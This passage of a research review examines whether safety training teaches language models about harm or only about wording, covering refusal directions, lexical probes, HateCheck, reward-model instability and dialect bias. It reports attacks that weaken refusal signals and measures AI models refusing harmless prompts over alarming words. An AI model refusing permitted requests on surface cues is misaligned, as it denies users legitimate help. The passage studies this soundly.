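### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make that connection directly. They first confirmed the separation in five model families, but found that it depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers.

They also examined three known ways of getting around a model's refusals. One weakened the refusal signal, another weakened the harmfulness signal, and the third weakened both. But once the model began writing its harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for two attacks and moderately for the third. So the signal may detect harm in a model's answer even when it misses the harm in the request.

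Their training method measures both signals in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. For harmful requests, the loss falls as each signal rises towards a set level. For harmless requests, the loss penalises either signal for being positive. Other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. Attacks succeeded between four and five times less often on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before. The method needs labels for which training requests are harmful, so it would repeat any confusion between harm and wording in those labels.

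Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal. Steering along any of them produced similar refusal rates but different styles of refusal, and removing a direction computed from all 11 types suppressed refusals broadly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing features linked to one category of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT selectively reduced refusals in that category. Zhao and colleagues had reported that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. A direction based on dangerous instructions may therefore be of little use for measuring insults or stereotypes.

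### Probes that learn surface patterns

A direction that separates harmful from harmless examples may represent something else that differs between them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this problem in probes trained to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same data sets, but their accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other sources. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on one new set and to 29.0% on another. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

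They then replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama classified only about 21% of these harmless requests correctly. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical phrasing of harmful requests, accuracy rose to 96–98%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so they had learned both the typical phrasing of harmful requests and the alarming words in them.

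The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them to classify requests, with at least 96.5% accuracy on every set. This suggests that the models had information about harm that the probes missed. But the reported results cover only ordinary instructions and plainly harmful requests, not the altered requests, which would have been a harder test.

The harmfulness directions could have the same problem. Chua and colleagues computed theirs from 300 harmful requests in one collection and 300 harmless conversations in another, and the two collections probably differ in phrasing as well as harm. A result from Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this concern. When a model wrongly refused harmless requests, its activations at the end of each request still resembled those for other harmless requests. A direction that tracked only alarming words would probably misclassify many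 of the refused requests.

### What a probe for implicit toxicity would add

Research on toxicity directions has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fitted their probes to Jigsaw's labels, and Yang and colleagues then graded the results with Detoxify, which Unitary trained on Jigsaw comments. Other studies define toxicity through a classifier or a list of words:

- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains its probes on a model's responses and labels a response toxic if Unitary's classifier scores it at 0.5 or more.
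- *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) deletes one token at a time and treats a token as toxic if deleting it lowers a classifier's score enough. In "Women are not as smart as men", the most likely candidate would be "not".
- Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, look for toxic features by feeding a model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. Suppressing one such feature brought GPT-2 Small's Detoxify score close to zero, though at that strength almost none of its output was fluent.

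These methods can find a direction for swearing and confirm with a related classifier that removing it reduces toxicity. They would probably miss a separate direction for contemptuous claims in ordinary words. Implicit toxicity seems harder to suppress even when measured by automatic scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DExperts, which adjusts a model's word probabilities as it writes. It found that no outputs scored as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, while 1.5% did on ToxiGen. The difference is small, but a classifier that misses implicit hate would understate it.

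A better probe would be trained on harmful statements without offensive words and harmless statements on the same subjects. The examples would need to be varied so that the probe couldn't rely on a single cue such as "not". A word-counting classifier trained on the same data should do no better than chance. If it did better, the data would still contain lexical cues.

Researchers could then measure a model along both the implicit direction and the swear-word direction, before and after DPO on toxic-rewritten pairs. If training taught the model only which words to avoid, its output should move along the swear-word direction and hardly at all along the implicit one. Movement along both would suggest that the pairs had a broader effect. Researchers would still need steering to check whether the model uses the implicit direction when it writes.

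*CausalDetox* comes closest to such a comparison. Wang and colleagues chose heads and computed steering vectors from the ToxiGen part of ParaTox, where much of the toxicity should be implicit, and applied them to prompts from ParaDetox. Llama-3-8B's toxicity fell from 0.475 to 0.363, compared with 0.364 using vectors from ParaDetox itself. This suggests that implicit and explicit toxicity share some internal basis, unless Vicuna added insults when it wrote the toxic paraphrases. Wang and colleagues did not report the opposite test, which would show whether vectors learned from mostly explicit pairs also reduce implicit toxicity.

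*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* provides directions for 39 checkpoints across the full training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, so researchers can examine how its representation of harmfulness develops. A similar series for implicit toxicity could show whether preference training changes the representation itself or only how the model uses it. The representation may largely form before preference training, since *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding text from the forum 4chan to a model's initial training data made toxicity easier for linear probes to detect.

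## Behavioural tests that separate harm from wording

Behavioural tests need only a model's responses, unlike probes, which require access to its activations. What those responses can establish depends on the texts chosen for the test.

### A crossed design

A crossed design has four cells, one for each combination of harm and lexical cues, with a separate score for each. The invented scores below give the percentage of texts in each cell that a model objects to, before and after training on toxic-rewritten pairs.

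| Cell | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with cues | "Women are too damn stupid to run a company" | 95 | 98 |
| Harmful, without cues | "Women should leave running companies to men" | 60 | 62 |
| Harmless, with cues | "Running a damn company is stupidly hard" | 40 | 70 |
| Harmless, without cues | "Running a company is very hard" | 5 | 6 |

Let $s_{hw}$ be the score of a cell, where $h$ is 1 for harmful texts and $w$ is 1 for texts with cues. The average effects of harm and wording are

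$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{01})+(s_{10}-s_{00})\big], \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{10})+(s_{01}-s_{00})\big]$$

Before training, $H$ is ½[(95 − 40) + (60 − 5)] = 55 and $W$ is ½[(95 − 60) + (40 − 5)] = 35. After training, $H$ is 42 and $W$ is 50, so the model has mainly become more sensitive to wording. On harmful texts alone, it looks slightly better after training because it objects to more of them in both cells.

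A model that objects to everything has an $H$ and a $W$ of 0, so these measures don't reward general caution. However, they can obscure a ceiling effect. After training, cues add 64 points for harmless texts but only 36 for harmful ones, partly because a score of 98 can hardly rise further. Researchers should therefore report all four cells as well as the averages.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) approximated this design with requests from public collections. Refusal rates were 100% for harmful requests with or without trigger words, 59% for harmless but alarming-sounding requests, and 8% for ordinary harmless requests. These rates give an $H$ of 66.5 and a $W$ of 25.5, but the two sets of harmless requests came from separate collections, so they also differ in style.

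### HateCheck and contrast sets

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, covers all four cells. It has 29 tests, and most of its cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* gives error rates for three language models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech.

| Test | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
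| Hateful: implied insults to a group | below 6% | 42% | 29% |
| Harmless: swearing | 6% | below 24% | 26% |
| Harmless: slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 71% | below 24% | 48% |
| Harmless: hate speech quoted to oppose it | 94% | 77% | 85% |

Llama-3 accepted most harmless swearing and rarely missed implied hate, so it clearly wasn't following a simple rule about swear words. It failed when someone used hateful words for a harmless purpose. Mistral was much more likely than Llama-3 to miss implied hate. A single accuracy score would not show these differences.

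Newer models make fewer errors. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four Chinese models, whose average accuracy across hateful and harmless cases was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Some of the remaining errors depended on which group a text mentioned. To measure this, the study used 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for all seven groups, and calculated each group's excess error:

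$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of hateful or harmless templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies template $t$ when it names group $g$, and 0 otherwise.

One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A crossed test that averages over groups would miss this kind of error.

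HateCheck's labels also need revision before anyone uses them to test detoxification. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but they are obviously toxic.

A contrast set pairs a test text with minimally edited versions, usually with a different correct label. Counterfactually augmented training uses similar edits, but contrast sets are only for testing. Researchers often report joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model labels both texts correctly. If errors on the two texts are independent, joint accuracy should equal $a_o a_e$, the accuracy on originals times the accuracy on edits. On the film reviews by Kaushik and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash scored 95.5% on originals and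 92.0% on edits, so independence would give a joint accuracy of 87.9%. The actual figure was 87.7%, so joint accuracy added almost no information beyond the two separate scores.

The separate scores were more informative. The four models correctly classified 78–90% of reviews that workers had edited from negative to positive, compared with 94–98% of the other reviews. When all four models were wrong about such an edit, their explanations often mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm, so faulty edits may have caused some of these errors. A toxic text edited to be harmless could similarly keep a hostile tone.

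### Harm without offensive words

ToxiGen and Implicit Hate are the usual sources of harmful text without offensive words. Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen in 2022 by giving the language model GPT-3 examples to imitate, producing about 274,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. For some statements, a toxicity classifier steered GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would misjudge. The toxic and benign statements mention the same groups, so a group's name doesn't reveal the label.

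The Implicit Hate dataset (ElSherief et al., 2021) contains tweets from US hate groups and their followers. It also includes written explanations of what the implicitly hateful tweets imply, which help judges decide whether a model's reply endorses the implied claim.

Neither collection pairs each harmful text with a harmless one that differs only in harm. A text without swear words can still contain lexical cues, such as words about crime or immigration that are more common in the hateful half.

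ToxiGen may also be easier to classify than real posts. In experiments by Zhang, Jiang and Zou, one Llama model separated ToxiGen's toxic and benign statements far better than a smaller one separated the tweets in Implicit Hate. The models and methods differed, but the gap is large enough that a test should include text written by people.

Some newer models still have trouble with implied hate, especially outside English. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts HateCheck to languages of Southeast Asia. In Tamil, Gemini recognised 98% of statements that openly attribute bad qualities to a group and 93% of implied insults. OpenAI's o3 recognised 87% and 79%, and DeepSeek 51% and 29%. DeepSeek's low score on the open statements suggests that its problem was partly with Tamil.

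### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). The much larger OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts, including a hard subset of 1,319, and a separate set of toxic prompts for comparison.

Refusal rates on XSTest from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to how current models behave. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026. Two other language models judged each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both judged it to be one. StrongREJECT, in the last column, is a set of harmful requests.

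| Model | XSTest, safe prompts refused | OR-Bench, hard prompts refused | StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

XSTest hardly distinguishes these models any more, since 0.4% is a single prompt, but OR-Bench's hard prompts still do. Gemini 3 Flash separated harmful from harmless requests best, while Haiku 4.5 refused the most requests of both kinds.

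The figures for Opus 5 are incomplete because a separate filter run by its provider blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 16.3% of the StrongREJECT requests. The filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the failures on harmless OR-Bench prompts. Researchers who want to know how training changed a model have to count these blocks separately.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Across all ten test sets in Jordan's study, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when counted by searching for typical opening phrases and 20.9% when counted by the judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because Opus often refused in conversational language.

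These benchmarks show that a model refuses some harmless requests, but not whether particular words are responsible. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took hard OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight open models. Replacing a word that the researchers expected to have no influence changed refusals by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that models respond to particular words, but the effect of a typical word is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the most influential word in each prompt.

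They also ranked 71,583 words by how far each one, added to the end of a prompt, moved Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. Adding the ten highest-ranked words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. An unexplained slur at the end of a question may change what the user seems to want, so replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test.

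The ranking also depended on the prompts. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile with prompts that the model already refused, but at the 70th with prompts that it normally answered. A fixed list of alarming words is therefore only a rough guide to the cues that influence a model.

### Flipping a reward model's preference

For a reward model $R$, researchers can change the wording of an answer and measure what happens to its lead over another answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this repeatedly during training. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a dispreferred answer $y^-$, the lead, or margin, is

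$$m = R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)$$

Their program creates up to $K$ edited versions of the preferred answer, leaving the prompt and the other answer alone. It removes headings and bullet points, cuts repetition, or neutralises overconfident and flattering phrases. If $m_k$ is the margin with edited version $k$, the change in margin and the flip indicator are

$$\Delta_k = |m - m_k|, \qquad F_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_k < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

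The sensitivity score $s$ is the average of $\Delta_k$ plus $\mu$ times the average of $F_k$, where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a flip. In an invented example, the margin starts at 0.8, falls to 0.5 when the program removes the bullet points, and falls to −0.2 when it also shortens the answer. The average change is 0.65, and half of the edits flip the preference. With $\mu = 0.2$, $s$ is 0.75.

Each pair then receives a training weight of $\max(0.1,\ 1-s)$, here 0.25, so the reward model learns less from pairs where its preference depends on presentation. Under this definition, a pair that the model already ranked wrongly also counts as a flip if the edited version still loses, so the flip rate partly measures ordinary errors.

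Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF on RM-Bench, whose hard cases present the worse answer more attractively. A reward model based on Qwen3-4B ranked 41.3% of these correctly after ordinary training and 50.0% with DynaCF. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so DynaCF removed the smaller model's bias towards presentation but left it no better than chance on these cases. On safety questions, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7% for the smaller model and from 90.2% to 91.3% for the larger one.

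The smaller model performed worse with scores computed only once, before training, than with ordinary training. Whether a pair encourages a shortcut evidently depends on what the model has already learned, so researchers can't identify every bad pair in advance by counting edits.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for the changes most likely to flip a preference. A reward model is unstable on a pair of answers if it ranks the originals correctly but reverses the order after a change that shouldn't affect how people rank them. One procedure, for paraphrases, finds the tokens that most influence the score and has GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the preference flips, up to 15 times. Another adds a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.

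| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly at first | Of these, flipped by paraphrasing | Of these, flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These results come from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data. They are worst-case figures, so they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would change a preference. The models were only moderately accurate to begin with, so many of their correct preferences may have been held by a narrow margin. The added phrases are a less convincing test than the paraphrases, because a warning that an answer may be harmful is new information if the reader believes it. Still, Beaver-7B was the least stable of the three models, even though it was trained specifically for safety.

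Neither study varied toxicity separately from offensive words. Researchers could do this by having a reward model compare a harmless answer that contains a swear word with a politely worded harmful one. A model that judged answers by their swear words would prefer the harmful answer, whereas one that detected harm should usually prefer the harmless one. People would have to rank the same answers first, since some developers have good reasons to penalise swearing.

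### Dialect and text about minority groups

If a model learns to avoid words instead of harm, speakers of some dialects and people who write about minority groups are likely to suffer most. Two 2021 studies found such side effects. In one, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues filtered training data and outputs, and steered a model with a classifier. Toxicity scores fell, but the models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters also often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high toxicity scores.

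Xu and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage for African American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They attributed it to misleading correlations in toxicity data. They tested methods including further training on non-toxic text, filtering and steering. Neither study trained models on pairs of toxic and rewritten text.

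The rewrites in ParaDetox are tidier and more formal than the originals, so a model trained on these pairs could plausibly learn to prefer standard English for its own sake.

Later studies have looked for dialect bias in reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate a preference benchmark into African American English and tested 17 reward models. All were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When someone asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the PIN, but it reversed the ranking when the question was in dialect.

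All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers put into dialect by rule-based machine translation. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored the standard version higher and 11 scored the dialect version higher, although two of those 11 differences were not significant. The awkwardness of the machine translations may therefore explain part of the penalty for dialect.

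Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no uniform penalty. Ten reward models scored the same answers to reasoning problems, with each problem written in both standard and African American English. The differences were small and depended on the task. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and dialect for logic and planning. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts scored higher in isolation than words that appeared only in the standard texts, so scores for single words don't predict how a model treats a whole text.

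*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models acting as judges more often gave tweets in African American English low ratings for positive traits, and that this bias was stronger when the models compared texts directly. Developers often use such comparisons to create preference pairs, so the pairs may contain the same bias.

These newer studies tested finished models, so they can't tell us how much of the bias came from detoxification. To isolate its effect, researchers could measure how well a model predicts the same messages in dialect and in standard English, before and after training. If $L$ is the average loss, the extra damage to dialect is

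$$D = \big(L^{\text{dialect}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{dialect}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(L^{\text{standard}}_{\text{after}} - L^{\text{standard}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

A positive $D$ means that training worsened predictions of dialect more than those of standard English. The same calculation can compare harmless texts that mention a minority group with harmless texts that don't.

### A protocol for models trained on pairs

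To find out what a model learned from toxic-rewritten pairs, researchers need to compare several versions of it:

- the model before training;
- the untrained model combined with a word list that flags offensive terms;
- a version trained on a random sample of the pairs;
- a version trained on equally many pairs, none of which differ only by the removal or replacement of an offensive word;
- a version trained on pairs that exclude one type of harm, such as claims that a group is incompetent.

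The test texts should fill all four cells of the crossed design, with similar topics, grammar and length in each. Their writers should not have seen the training pairs, and several people should agree on whether each text is harmful. As with the data for a probe, a word-counting classifier should do no better than chance on held-out texts without offensive words.

Each version of the model then responds to every text. Human judges, who don't know which version wrote each response, record whether it repeats, endorses or adds harm, and whether it objects to something harmless. With 400 texts per cell and an objection rate near 50%, the standard error of each cell is 2.5 points. $H$ and $W$ have the same standard error, and a change in either between two versions has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points if the errors are independent. A change of 10 points would therefore be fairly clear,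 but a change of 3 would not.

| Comparison | Result if the model learned about harm | Result if it learned words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts without cues, before and after training | Fewer harmful responses | Little change |
| Harmless texts with cues, before and after training | No more objections | More objections |
| Trained model and word list | The trained model does better in both of these cells | Both make similar errors |
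| Training with and without purely lexical edits | Most of the improvement remains without them | Most of it disappears |
| Excluded type of harm | Improvement even without familiar cues | Improvement only where familiar cues occur |

A model could easily learn some of both, in which case $H$ and $W$ would both rise. The results would show how much each contributed, and training without purely lexical edits would help identify which pairs were responsible.

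Removing lexical edits can't remove every shortcut. The remaining rewrites may still be more formal or more optimistic than the originals, and they may share the habits of whoever wrote them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, for example, describes a detector that recognised GPT-4o's paraphrases with 94.6% accuracy but Claude's with only 72.5%. Test texts should therefore come from several writers. They should also be new, since models may have seen HateCheck and the other public collections during their initial training.

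Training on the pairs may only teach the model to act on harm it could already detect. To test this, researchers can take the model before that training, ask it to classify the same texts, and instruct it to avoid harmful claims in its responses. If the instruction works as well as the training, the pairs probably added little to what the model had already learned about harm.
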